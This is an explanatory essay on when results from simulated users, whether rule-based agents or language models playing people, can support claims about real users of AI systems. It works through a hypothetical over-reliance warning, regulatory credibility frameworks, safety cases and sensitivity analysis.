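# Synthetic Agent Populations as Evidence for Claims about Human–AI Systems

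## Synthetic populations and the claims made from them

A synthetic population is a set of simulated people that developers and researchers use in place of recruited volunteers to test AI systems. The simulated people send requests to the system and act on its answers, and the testers count what happens. Some simulated people are small programs that follow written rules. Others are language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, playing the part of users. Both kinds produce numbers that someone will eventually want to use to make decisions about real people.

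Suppose a company is considering adding a warning to its AI assistant that an answer may be wrong. It wants to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The team creates 10,000 simulated users and gives each of them one wrong answer. Of the 5,000 who see no warning, 2,000 accept the answer, compared with 1,400 of the 5,000 who see the warning. Over-reliance is therefore 40% without the warning and 28% with it, a relative reduction of 30% (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 34%). A manager proposes writing "the warning reduces over-reliance by 30%" in the release decision.

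The arithmetic is correct, but no person has seen the warning yet. Whether the sentence belongs in the document depends first on where the simulated users' behaviour came from.

### Agents that follow written rules

In a rule-based population, the modeller writes the rules agents use to make decisions. The agents usually come in a few archetypes, or user types, such as trusting, sceptical or hurried. Each archetype has its own numbers, such as how much it trusts the assistant at the start or how much effort a check takes. A fixed parameter is a number that the modeller sets without estimating it from human data and holds constant through the study.

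*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates a person reading a list of answers to a question, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. When the agent meets an answer to a medical question, for example, it first guesses whether a person or an AI wrote it. The program then computes the expected value of accepting, checking or discarding the answer, based on the agent's current trust in that type of source, the stakes of the subject (0.95 for medicine, 0.20 for casual explanations) and the agent's remaining effort budget. The agent chooses the option with the highest value. Checking uses up effort, more of it when the text is hard to judge, and gives the right verdict with probability 0.80.

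The program then updates the agent's trust, which is the share of good answers in a running tally. An agent with 8 good and 4 bad on its tally has trust of 8/12, or 0.67. If the agent checks the next answer and it is good, the answer counts in full and trust rises to 9/13, or 0.69. A good answer accepted unchecked counts for only 0.3, so trust barely rises. The program then moves to the next answer. In the main run, 200 agents read 50 lists of ten answers each.

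Zerhoudi says openly that the answers are real texts but the behaviour is simulated. Figures such as the 0.80 come from earlier surveys and experiments because there is no public record of real people clicking through and checking such mixed lists.

Suppose the team with the warning had used agents of this sort. If we ignore discarding and the effort budget, an agent that checks a share *v* of wrong answers and catches 80% of those it checks accepts a share 1 − 0.8*v* of all wrong answers. Over-reliance is then 40% when *v* is 0.75 and 28% when *v* is 0.90. So a modeller who assumes that the warning raises checking from 75% to 90% has already written the 30% cut in over-reliance into the program. Running 10,000 agents narrows the interval around the figure but provides no further evidence about people. Results are less obvious in advance when agents also influence each other, as in the population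 that Biswas (2026) simulates in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, but the modeller still supplies the parameters.

### Language models that play users

A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to act as a person using an AI system. The modeller writes a description rather than a decision rule, and the model produces behaviour from that description and from what it learned in training. The description can come from a persona, a task instruction or a real person's records.

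Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, assembled 8.3 billion personas, or sets of attributes, drawing on 1,290 attributes that include age bracket, English proficiency and tolerance for risk. A program generated some of the records from statistics on how attributes occur together, and others come from real biographies, reviews and survey answers. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a simulation framework that draws on these records, cautions that they match real statistics only one attribute at a time and represent no real population. Language-model populations also use archetypes and fixed settings. For *Back in Style* (2026), a study of simulated customers, a sociolinguist set by hand how strongly each of eight customer types shows each style trait, from none to high.

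A task instruction is closer to an actor's brief. The best-known examples come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents. In one task, the language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and she says very little. The agent being tested never sees this instruction. At each turn, the program gives the language model the instruction and the conversation so far, including the agent's latest message, and samples Mei's next message. When the model produces a stop marker, the program checks whether the shop's database matches the single correct end state, in which the bottle is being returned and nothing else has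 changed, and whether the agent's messages contain the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The sadness and brevity are inputs to the simulation. Scripts in the benchmark's successor likewise prescribe a demeanour, such as that of a mysterious person who reveals little. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) adapts those scripts for human participants, keeping every goal and constraint but dropping the demeanour, because people bring their own. The scripts therefore partly determine how simulated customers behave when the agent gets something wrong, which for real customers has to be learned by observing them.

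The richest descriptions use real people's records. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. For each participant, they gave a model the interview transcript, survey answers or both, told it to imitate that person, and asked it a question whose real answer they had held back. Researchers often call such a simulated person a digital twin. Digital twins are convenient to test because their answers can be compared with the real person's, at least for questions that person has answered.

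### Why teams use them, and what they get

The first reasons to use simulated users are cost and speed. Li and colleagues estimate that recruiting, scheduling and running a human study takes weeks, while a first round of simulated trials takes hours. A team can also change its product and test it again on exactly the same simulated users. Repeating a trial is informative even when nothing has changed, because the language model words its messages differently each time. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try but had only about a 25% chance of completing a task on eight tries out of eight.

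Teams also use simulation to study people they can hardly recruit and situations they would rather not create. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies for industry partners. In one, 200 simulated specialists in each of four roles, including oncology pharmacists, reviewed the same patient record. In another, a firm wanted to see reactions to new contract terms without trying untested wording on its clients. A study of a car assistant used 50 pairs of simulated drivers that could not be recruited in real life, because the two drivers in each pair were identical except that one volunteered preferences and the other waited for the assistant to ask. When the driver wanted to cancel a stop, volunteering preferences raised the rate at which the assistant satisfied them by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on which language model simulated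 the driver.

That is a large spread for what is nominally one effect, and it shows what kind of result a synthetic population yields: a contrast inside the simulation. Write $Y(1)$ for what a real user would do with the warning and $Y(0)$ for what the same user would do without it. The team wants

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

the average difference over its real users. Its simulation gives the same difference for simulated outcomes. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, point out that the two need not coincide, however many simulated users the team adds.

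Within the simulation, the comparison is as clean as in a randomised trial because the team alone decides who sees the warning. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, give an example of 1,000 simulated discussion threads, run with and without a bot that replies to the first uncivil message. Severe harassment develops in 30% of threads without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never makes a thread worse, then 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 73%, of the threads that escalated without the bot would not have escalated with it. The same calculation for the warning gives 1 − 0.28/0.40, so 30% of the simulated users who accepted the wrong answer without the warning would not have accepted it with the warning. This is a proper causal claim about simulated users. Goyal and colleagues call such figures "simulator-conditional causal estimates" and want each labelled "in simulation".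 The interval of 26% to 34% needs the same label because, as Zhu and colleagues say of their own intervals, it covers variation within the simulated design but not the differences between simulated and real users.

### Terms for claims and tests

The manager's sentence is an incomplete operational claim because it doesn't specify the people or the setting. An operational claim states what will happen when named people use a named system in a named setting, and is made to support a decision. Adding the missing details leads to the target quantity, which is the exact number the claim is about, with its population, outcome, comparison and period. For the warning, this might be the share of wrong answers that adult users accept with the warning compared to without it, in the first three months after release.

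Verification checks whether a simulation does what its specification says, while validation checks whether it agrees with the world well enough for a stated use. Li and colleagues ran 400 trials to see whether simulated users showed the behaviour in their personas, or suppressed it where they should, and the users behaved correctly in 366 of them (91.5%). They list this among their validation studies, but under these definitions it is verification, because it tests whether a simulated user with an impatient persona acts impatiently. Only data from people can show whether impatient people act that way.

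Red-teaming is a search for inputs, users or conditions that make a system, or the test of it, fail. It places weaker requirements on a synthetic population than estimation does, because a failure that one odd simulated user reveals may be worth fixing even if such users are rare.

"Calibration" has three meanings in this literature, and they call for different work.

- Parameter calibration happens before the result. The modeller chooses the simulation's settings and population weights so that its output matches human data, for example by adjusting the share of hurried users until simulated checking rates equal observed ones.
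- Statistical correction happens after it. The analyst takes a sample in which both human and simulated outcomes are known, measures how far the simulation is off, and adjusts the estimate. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "statistical calibration".
- Calibration error is a score, and computing it changes nothing in the simulation. It is the average gap between an AI system's success rates with simulated and with real users, across levels of task difficulty.

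The formula for the score comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares simulated users with 451 real ones:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks at difficulty level $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the success rates at that level. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The AI system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks with simulated users and 80% with real ones, and on 40% of hard tasks with simulated users and 50% with real ones. Both averages are 65%, so comparing them shows no difference, but the calibration error is 0.10.

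### Three positions on the central question

When does a contrast measured in a synthetic population support an operational claim about real people, and how strong a claim can it support? Hullman and colleagues sort the answers into three groups.

Some researchers treat simulated people as substitutes for humans. They compare the two in a setting where human data exist and, if the match is good, rely on the simulation alone in related settings. The best argument for doing so is that some human studies will never take place, because the group is too small, the questionnaire too long or the situation too dangerous, and a simulation that has matched people in a related setting is better than a guess. On this view the manager may keep the 30% figure if the match carries over to the new warning. Persson and colleagues object that confirming the match for a new intervention requires human outcomes,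 so a test on simulated users is "correct only by assumption".

Others use simulation as a screening tool before human studies. Zhu and colleagues, for example, describe their results as hypotheses to test later with people. Screening is attractive because if the warning does nothing for real users, the company has lost only one human test. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because if simulated users ignore a warning that would have worked, the team drops it and never finds out. Under this approach, the 30% gives the manager a reason to run a trial but plays no part in the release decision.

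The remaining position treats simulated outcomes as auxiliary data to be corrected. The team recruits a sample of real users, compares their behaviour with the simulation's predictions for them, and uses the difference to correct the estimate from the larger simulation. This approach does not require assuming that the simulation is accurate. The human sample guards against bias, and a good simulation makes the estimate more precise. The sample must represent the users in the claim and be large enough to measure the simulation's error. Hullman and colleagues, who favour this approach for confirming hypotheses, acknowledge that a team that has recruited that many people might be just as satisfied with the human data alone.

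## Stating the claim and how much evidence it needs

The manager may need thousands of human participants, a few dozen or none, depending on what the sentence in the release decision means and what happens if it is wrong. The sentence "The warning reduces over-reliance by 30%" doesn't make either clear.

### From a loose sentence to a target quantity

Medical device makers face the same problem when they submit simulation results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency issued guidance on such submissions in November 2023 and explained it in a webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). A device maker starts by stating a question of interest, which should be about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but a maker could ask whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture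 under the worst radial load it expects.

The manager's 30% describes the model. To turn the sentence into a claim about the world, the team has to fill in five details:

- System version: release 4.2 of the assistant, which prints "This answer may be wrong" under any answer that fails a confidence check.
- People: adults with an account who ask at least one factual question.
- Outcome: the user copies or acts on a wrong answer without opening a source. Subject experts decide which answers are wrong, using a random sample.
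- Comparison: the same release without the warning, with accounts assigned at random.
- Period: the first three months after release.

The target quantity is the relative reduction in the share of wrong answers that these users accept, $1 - a_1/a_0$, where $a_1$ is the share with the warning in place and $a_0$ is the share without it.

The product differs from the simulation in at least two ways. Every wrong answer in the simulated warning group carried the warning, but in the product some wrong answers will pass the confidence check and appear without it. Real users will also see the warning over three months and may stop reading it, while each simulated user saw only one wrong answer.

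The team also has to decide whether to average over answers or over users. Suppose 900 light users get one wrong answer each and accept half of them, while 100 heavy users get 11 each and accept a fifth. The average user accepts 47% of the wrong answers they get, but users together accept 33.5% of all wrong answers (670 of 2,000). This choice made no difference in the simulation because everyone in it got exactly one wrong answer.

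A warning can also lead users to reject right answers. The share of right answers they reject is therefore a second target quantity, and the simulation as described has no data on it.

### A ladder of claims

A simulation that supports a modest claim may not support a more ambitious one. The table orders claims by how much evidence they need from outside the simulation, from least to most.

| Claim | Example for the warning | What must also be true |
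|---|---|---|
| A mechanism can occur | Some users accept a wrong answer because they overlook the warning | At least a few real users behave as those simulated users did |
| An effect has a given direction | The warning lowers over-reliance | The simulation does not exaggerate the warning's effect by 12 percentage points or more |
| Design A beats design B | A warning above the answer works better than one below it | The simulation's errors for the two designs differ by less than the simulated gap between them |
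| An effect has a given size | The warning cuts over-reliance by 30% | The simulation's errors with and without the warning cancel out |
| An absolute rate is a given number | Users accept 28% of wrong answers when they see the warning | Simulated users accept as often as real ones, and the mix of people and questions is right |
| A rare harm stays below a bound | Fewer than 1 user in 10,000 comes to serious harm | The simulation contains the routes to that harm, at least as often as they occur in life |

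This order reflects how much a team usually has to know, but one claim doesn't always imply the next. For example, a company can calculate an absolute rate from its logs without knowing what effect any warning has.

The middle of the ladder is easier to follow with a little algebra. Let $s_1 = 0.28$ and $s_0 = 0.40$ be the simulated acceptance rates with and without the warning, and let $e_1 = s_1 - a_1$ and $e_0 = s_0 - a_0$ be the simulation's errors. Then

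$$a_1 - a_0 = (s_1 - s_0) - (e_1 - e_0) = -0.12 - (e_1 - e_0).$$

The warning helps real users as long as $e_1 - e_0$ is greater than −0.12. Even large errors don't change this conclusion if they are similar in both conditions. For example, if simulated users are 10 points too trusting in both conditions, the real rates are 30% without the warning and 18% with it, which is still a drop of 12 points.

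The manager's figure of a 30% relative reduction would be wrong under that error, though, because a fall from 30% to 18% is a relative reduction of 40%. Suppose instead that the simulation doubles both rates, so that the real ones are 20% and 14%. The relative reduction is then 30%, as the manager wrote, but the drop is only 6 percentage points. A claim about size therefore has to state whether it is in percentage points or relative terms, and the team has to argue that the errors are equal in the first case or proportional in the second.

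Ranking two designs is usually harder than showing that one of them has an effect, because the difference to detect is smaller. If simulated over-reliance is 28% with one warning and 26% with another, a 2-point difference in the simulation's error between the two warnings is enough to erase the ranking. A claim that one design beats another also has to cover every outcome the team cares about. If the team compared only over-reliance, a warning so alarming that people also rejected correct answers would win.

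The evidence that simulations get the direction of an effect right is weaker than it first looks, although many researchers consider direction safe to infer from them. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. If both figures held for one model, a significant simulated result would be about equally likely whether or not the human experiment had found an effect, so a team could learn almost nothing from it about whether people show the effect. The figures are maxima that may come from different models, and a non-significant human result does not prove that there is no effect. Still, a team that claims a direction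 should know how often its simulation finds effects that human experiments do not.

A claim on the bottom rung needs much less evidence. If a simulated user mentions a second medicine halfway through a conversation and the assistant then recommends a dangerous dose, the team has learned that the assistant can make this error. The team has to assume only that a real person might write such a message.

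Evidence that supports one claim often does not support another, even within the same study. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an electricity supplier that wants to know whether a cheaper overnight tariff would persuade households to charge their cars at night. A simulated survey might get the average willingness to switch right but exaggerate the response to a price change. It might also miss that many renters have no charger at home. To support a claim about actual charging, the supplier would need charging records. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, who work at a company called Artificial Societies, match each research use to its own selection from eleven tests and refuse to set one pass mark for all uses. A team that wants to call simulated and real results equivalent has to decide in advance how large a difference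 it will accept.

### How regulators set the bar

The FDA's device guidance builds on *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers known as V&V 40. The 2018 edition is still current. The device maker determines how much evidence is enough based on the role the simulation will play in the decision, and neither document sets a general accuracy threshold.

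The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering the question of interest. Its description covers what the model represents, where the inputs come from and what other evidence will bear on the decision. Model risk then combines two ratings. The first, model influence, is the weight of the simulated results relative to the other evidence, such as animal or clinical data. The second, the consequence of a wrong decision, reflects both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which ranges from minor inconvenience for a patient to serious injury or death.

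Model risk then determines how rigorous each check has to be. For instance, engineers comparing a model with a laboratory test might use one physical sample, several, or enough for a statistical analysis, and a medium risk could justify several. Before the checks, the device maker chooses how rigorous each one will be and explains why the planned evidence would be enough, preferably getting the FDA's opinion on the plan. Afterward, it has to argue again, using the actual results, that the evidence is enough.

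In a worked example from ASME (2026), a simulated test identifies which size of tibial tray, a part of a knee implant, is the worst case for fatigue testing. This is a modest use of simulation because a physical test can follow. Simulated users can similarly identify which version of a warning people should test first.

FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), finalized in June, extends the framework to drugs. It uses the same two ratings and explicitly covers agent-based models and machine learning. It recommends rating model influence as high whenever simulated results are the only support for a decision. When the influence and consequence ratings differ, the higher one may determine the model risk, and the drug developer has to justify the choice. The guidance is not legally binding, but a team working with simulated users can use its form.

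Vehicle law is stricter about the distance between simulation and reality. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, publishes, sets binding conditions for using virtual tests to approve fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer must:

- justify the mismatch it tolerates between simulated and real results, given the purpose of the test;
- find the parameters that affect the output most, and give distributions or intervals for those it cannot pin down;
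- quantify the uncertainty that comes from its modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different kinds of model;
- carry all these uncertainties through to the result and add safety margins where they are large.

The approval authority may also run its own physical tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, without changing the conditions for virtual testing.

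These conditions would have changed the manager's sentence. The rule-based version of the warning study fixed the catch rate for checked answers at 80%. If that rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and checking still rose from 75% to 90%, the relative reduction would range from 16% to 42%, much wider than the sampling interval of 26% to 34%.

Worldwide rules on driverless systems are not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on 24 June 2026. The regulation includes requirements for validated virtual test environments. However, the United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July as a draft. Under the treaty, it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

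### Where the analogy with simulated people weakens

The FDA's device guidance applies to models built from first principles, such as Newton's laws, and excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models. V&V 40 likewise covers physics-based models. Neither covers simulated users, which is reasonable.

When an implant model matches laboratory tests at a few loads, an engineer has further reason to trust it at another load, because its equations have also passed tests in bridges, engines and aircraft. No similarly tested law connects a prompt about a hurried user to what hurried people do. If simulated users responded to last year's warning as real users did, that match is nearly the only evidence that the simulation will be accurate for this year's warning.

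Simulated users also differ from physical models in how they can be refined. Engineers can usually reduce a physical model's numerical error by computing in smaller steps, and can estimate the error that remains. Chidichimo and colleagues found that describing the simulated person in more detail, the obvious refinement for a simulated user, improved predictions for some language models and made them worse for others.

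Regulators accept some evidence that looks more like a synthetic population. In an in silico clinical trial, as the FDA calls it, a device maker simulates a device in many virtual patients and may compare their whole range with population data without validating each one. But each virtual patient is a model of a body, and the equations still apply. Vehicle simulations are closer to a synthetic population, since the environment model in the EUR-Lex text can include interaction with other road users. Physics supports the simulated brakes but is little help in predicting whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. For drug models, the FDA expects structure and parameters to agree with known pharmacology and physiology where relevant, which again is knowledge from outside the simulation.

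The two ratings still apply, because they concern the decision and would make sense for any kind of evidence. But at the same model risk, a team simulating people needs more direct comparison with humans than an engineer simulating metal needs with real metal, because less of the support for the team's simulation can come from other sources.

### Writing the link down as a safety case

A safety case states the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, gives evidence for it, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. A careful one also lists the objections that would defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. The new UN vehicle rules rely on this approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a parallel UN draft, describes a preference for safety assurance over explicit performance metrics, with internal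 and external audits. The format suits simulated users because they have no agreed pass mark either.

For the warning, the team might retreat from 30% to a claim about direction and write:

- Claim: in the first three months, adults using release 4.2 accept a smaller share of wrong answers with the warning feature than without it.
- Evidence: over-reliance was 12 points lower in the simulated group that saw the warning. In an earlier test of a different warning, the simulation overstated the effect on real users by 5 points.
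- Argument: the simulation would have to overstate the effect by at least 12 points for the claim to be false, and the earlier overstatement was less than half of that.

The argument line connects the simulation to the real world, but release documents tend to leave it out. Writing it down lets colleagues challenge it.

Simulated users may process every word of a prompt, while real people skim. If only 40% of real users notice the warning, and those who do respond as the simulated users did, over-reliance falls by 4.8 points instead of 12. It would still be true that the warning reduces over-reliance, but not that it reduces it by 30%.

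A more serious objection is that people may come to read a missing warning as a sign that the answer is right, since the product shows the warning only when an answer fails the confidence check. If the check catches half of all wrong answers, and acceptance falls from 40% to 28% for those but rises from 40% to 55% for the rest, users would accept 41.5% of wrong answers overall, more than without the feature. The simulation couldn't detect this effect because every wrong answer in the warning group carried the warning. The team could rerun it with unflagged answers mixed in to see whether the effect can occur, but to learn how strong it is, they would have to watch people use the feature for a few weeks.

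A third objection is that the match may come from the language model having memorized the earlier test's results, if they were public before the developers trained it. Hullman and colleagues also raise this threat. The team can easily answer the objection by checking the dates.

The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may stop looking for objections too early. Someone with no stake in the release should write part of the list of objections.

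### Two button labels and a medical chatbot

Suppose the same company must label a button under each answer either "Check sources" or "Where this came from". In simulation, 31% of users click the first and 27% click the second. The claim is that one design beats another, and the target quantity is the difference in clicks per answer shown, among all adult users of release 4.2, in the first month.

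Model influence is high because nobody plans to collect other evidence. The consequence of a wrong decision is low, since some people would miss a button and the team could change the label back within a day. Because these ratings are so far apart, the team has to justify its overall rating. "Low" is defensible because even a completely wrong simulation would do little damage.

The stakes are low enough that the simulation only has to be better than a coin toss. Suppose the labels' true click rates differ by 3 points and the simulation picks the better label 60% of the time. Following it gains an average of 0.3 points over tossing a coin, or 300 clicks per 100,000 answers. That gain is worth an afternoon of simulation but would hardly justify a human study. The team should check that the simulation displayed both labels properly, pick the winner and record that it did better in simulation.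 The result doesn't support a claim that the label raises clicks by 4 points.

The low rating applies only to this button. If the button instead shared a user's medical records with an outside company, a label that drew more clicks by being vague could do real harm, and the team would need to find out what people think they are agreeing to.

Now suppose the company wants to release a chatbot that advises people about symptoms. "The chatbot is safe" differs by one word from the FDA's example of an overly broad question, so the team would have to break it into several target quantities. One might be the share of adults with symptoms needing same-day care who seek it within 24 hours. The team would compare this share between people who use the chatbot and people who use whatever they normally would, over the first six months. Another quantity might be an upper bound on how often someone comes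 to serious harm after following the chatbot's advice. These claims are at the top of the ladder, where the simulation has to get the size of an effect right or reproduce rare events.

If simulated patients are the only evidence, influence and consequence are both high, and so is the model risk. The FDA's drug guidance notes that validation against independent data can be essential, as it surely is here. There is also reason to doubt simulated patients, because they failed to predict the problems real people had in a trial of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues.

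The simulation is still useful. A simulated patient might describe indigestion, mention pain in the left arm three messages later and receive advice to wait until morning. The team can fix that failure before release. It can also use simulated patients to choose which of several versions to test in a human trial, much as the engineers chose a tibial tray.

A trial with real people would then provide the main evidence for the claim about same-day care, so the simulation would have less influence on the release decision. The consequences of a wrong decision would be as serious as before. A trial of ordinary size may not include a single case of a very rare harm, so the team also needs to monitor for such harms after release. The safety case should first address the objection that real patients leave out symptoms they don't know are important. Results from simulated patients whose prompts list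 every symptom cannot address this objection.

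## Checking the simulation before comparing it with people

A team can find many faults in a simulation before recruiting human participants. It can check that the program follows its specification and find out which assumptions most affect the result. Passing these checks doesn't show that real users behave like the simulated ones. But human studies are expensive, and a simulation that fails these checks isn't ready for one.

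### A population of 400 agents

The model that Biswas built of agents who influence each other is small enough to follow step by step. At each of 100 steps, 400 agents face a task that they can solve alone, hand to an AI without checking its answer, or hand to the AI and then verify. The program gives each option a utility:

- Solving alone is worth the agent's own chance of success, minus an effort that grows with the difficulty of the task.
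- Accepting is worth the agent's trust in the AI, minus the cost of using it.
- Verifying is worth the score the agent expects after catching and repairing errors, minus the cost of using the AI and the cost of checking.

The agent then picks option $k$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\theta U_k}}{\sum_j e^{\theta U_j}},$$

where $U_k$ is the option's utility and $\theta$ is the agent's decisiveness. If there were only two options and their utilities differed by 0.1, an agent with a decisiveness of 10 would pick the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with a decisiveness of 6 would do so 65% of the time. The main runs use 10.

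Each agent also learns by keeping a tally of correct, partly correct and wrong AI answers. Its trust in the AI is the expected share of correct answers plus half the expected share of partly correct ones. When an agent checks an answer, the program adds to the tally for that answer's true category. When an agent accepts an answer without checking it, the program adds a smaller amount that leans towards a better category than the true one, so agents who rarely check tend to overrate a poor AI.

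The peer effect is one extra term. The program adds $s\pi$ to the utility of accepting, where $\pi$ is the share of the agent's neighbours who accepted without checking at the last step and $s$ is the strength of social influence. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 cuts verification from 29% of choices to 0.2%. The over-reliance score rises from 0.30 to 0.52. (This score averages over all tasks and counts a partly correct answer as half an error, so it isn't the share of wrong answers that agents accept.)

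Biswas then tries three remedies with $s$ at 0.3. Making colleagues' checks visible raises verification to 100%. Damping the influence of unchecked use lowers the over-reliance score from 0.49 to 0.39, and making checks easier raises verification only from 4% to 12%. Biswas calls the policy implications "conditional and qualitative", to be tested in experiments. That caution is warranted because the ranking depends on how strong the modeller made each remedy, so these results alone are not enough reason for a product team to choose visible checks over easier ones. Biswas gave visible checking a weight of 1.0, more than three times the weight of visible unchecked use, and at lower weights verification recovers only partially.

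### A tipping point that depends on one number

Biswas also analyses a simplified version in which agents choose only between accepting unchecked and being careful. Let $u$ be the share who accept unchecked and $c$ the advantage of care when nobody else accepts unchecked. The population is in a steady state when

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta(su - c)}}.$$

A higher $u$ makes accepting more attractive, which raises $u$ further. The strength of this feedback depends on the product $\theta s$. The S-shaped curve on the right-hand side has a maximum slope of 1/4, so when $u$ rises by one percentage point, that side rises by at most $\theta s/4$ points. If $\theta s$ is below 4, any disturbance dies out and there is a single stable state. If it is above 4, there can be two stable states, but only when $c$ lies in a certain range.

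With a decisiveness of 10 and social influence of 0.6, the product is 6 and the range for $c$ is about 0.26 to 0.34. At $c = 0.30$, the population can settle with either 7% or 93% accepting without checking. Where it settles depends on where it started (hysteresis), so a population that has moved to 93% stays there after whatever moved it is removed.

If we lower the decisiveness to 6 and change nothing else, the product falls to 3.6, tipping is impossible at any $c$, and the only steady state at $c = 0.30$ is 50%. No run with the decisiveness fixed at 10 would show this. Whether a population can tip matters to anyone planning a warning, because in one that tips, a late warning may have to be much stronger than an early one.

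The full model showed no such hysteresis. Populations that started with low trust ended in the same state as those that started with high trust at every level of social influence, even with the decisiveness raised to 30. Biswas's explanation is that agents differ from one another and the advantage of care keeps shifting as they learn, which smooths the transition. So although the equation and the full model come from the same author and theory, someone who had only the equation would expect a sudden collapse in checking rather than the slow decline that the full model predicts.

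### Why more runs don't help

Biswas ran each main setting with 20 seeds, the starting values for the program's random numbers, and averaged the results. Averaging removes the luck of a single run, which is only one of the ways a simulation can be wrong. Let $\hat y_n$ be the average over $n$ seeds, $y$ the real value, and $m(\phi)$ the average that the program would reach after endless runs with parameters $\phi$. If $\phi^*$ are the true parameter values, then

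$$\hat y_n - y = \underbrace{\hat y_n - m(\phi)}_{\text{random error}} + \underbrace{m(\phi) - m(\phi^*)}_{\text{parameter error}} + \underbrace{m(\phi^*) - y}_{\text{structural error}}.$$

Increasing the number of seeds from 20 to 2,000 makes the typical random error ten times smaller, but it doesn't change the parameter error or the structural error.

In the version without peers, Biswas reports 95% intervals below 0.01. Varying the social influence parameter across its range changes the over-reliance score by 0.22, so uncertainty about this parameter affects the score far more than the random seeds do.

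The same holds for the company's warning. Suppose the modeller sets simulated users to check 90% of answers that carry the warning, but real users check only 80%. Both catch 80% of the errors in the answers they check. The simulated rate of over-reliance converges on 28%, while the real rate is 36%. This is a parameter error, and changing 90% to 80% would fix it. But if real users also stop reading the warning after a week, and the program has no rule for users getting used to it, no parameter value can reproduce that change.

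### Finding the assumptions that matter

A modeller can change one parameter slightly and see what happens, but this describes the model at a single point. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) contrasts such local checks with global sensitivity analysis, which covers the whole range of every parameter. The Morris method is a common first step because it is fairly cheap:

1. Give each parameter a range and divide the range into levels.
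2. Pick a random combination of values and run the simulation.
3. Change one parameter by a step, run again, and divide the change in the output by the size of the step. The result is an elementary effect. Do the same for each of the other parameters.
4. Repeat from $r$ random starting points.

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) gives the two summaries for parameter $j$, whose elementary effects are $E_j^{(1)}, \dots, E_j^{(r)}$ with mean $\bar E_j$:

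$$\mu_j^* = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \bigl|E_j^{(i)}\bigr|, \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\bigl(E_j^{(i)} - \bar E_j\bigr)^2}.$$

A parameter with a small $\mu^*$ has little effect on the output, so the modeller can fix it at one value. If $\mu^*$ is large and $\sigma$ is small, the parameter has much the same effect across the parameter space. If $\sigma$ is large, the effect depends on the parameter's own value or on the other parameters.

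In the rule-based warning study, over-reliance is $1 - kv$, where $k$ is the catch rate and $v$ is the checking rate. Suppose $k$ ranges from 60% to 90% and $v$ from 50% to 90%, and each step crosses the whole range. Raising $v$ lowers over-reliance by 24 percentage points when $k$ is 60% and by 36 when $k$ is 90%, so $\mu^*$ is 30 points and $\sigma$ is 6. Raising $k$ lowers it by 15 points when $v$ is 50% and by 27 when $v$ is 90%, so $\mu^*$ is 21 points and $\sigma$ is 6. Both parameters matter, but if the team can measure only one of them in real people, it should measure how often they check.

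When Biswas applied the method to the whole model, task difficulty (0.29) and AI quality (0.12) had the largest $\mu^*$. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the cost of checking (0.15) and decisiveness (0.10) had the largest values. Biswas compared the three remedies under these conditions but held decisiveness at 10, so the comparison did not vary one of the two parameters that matter most there.

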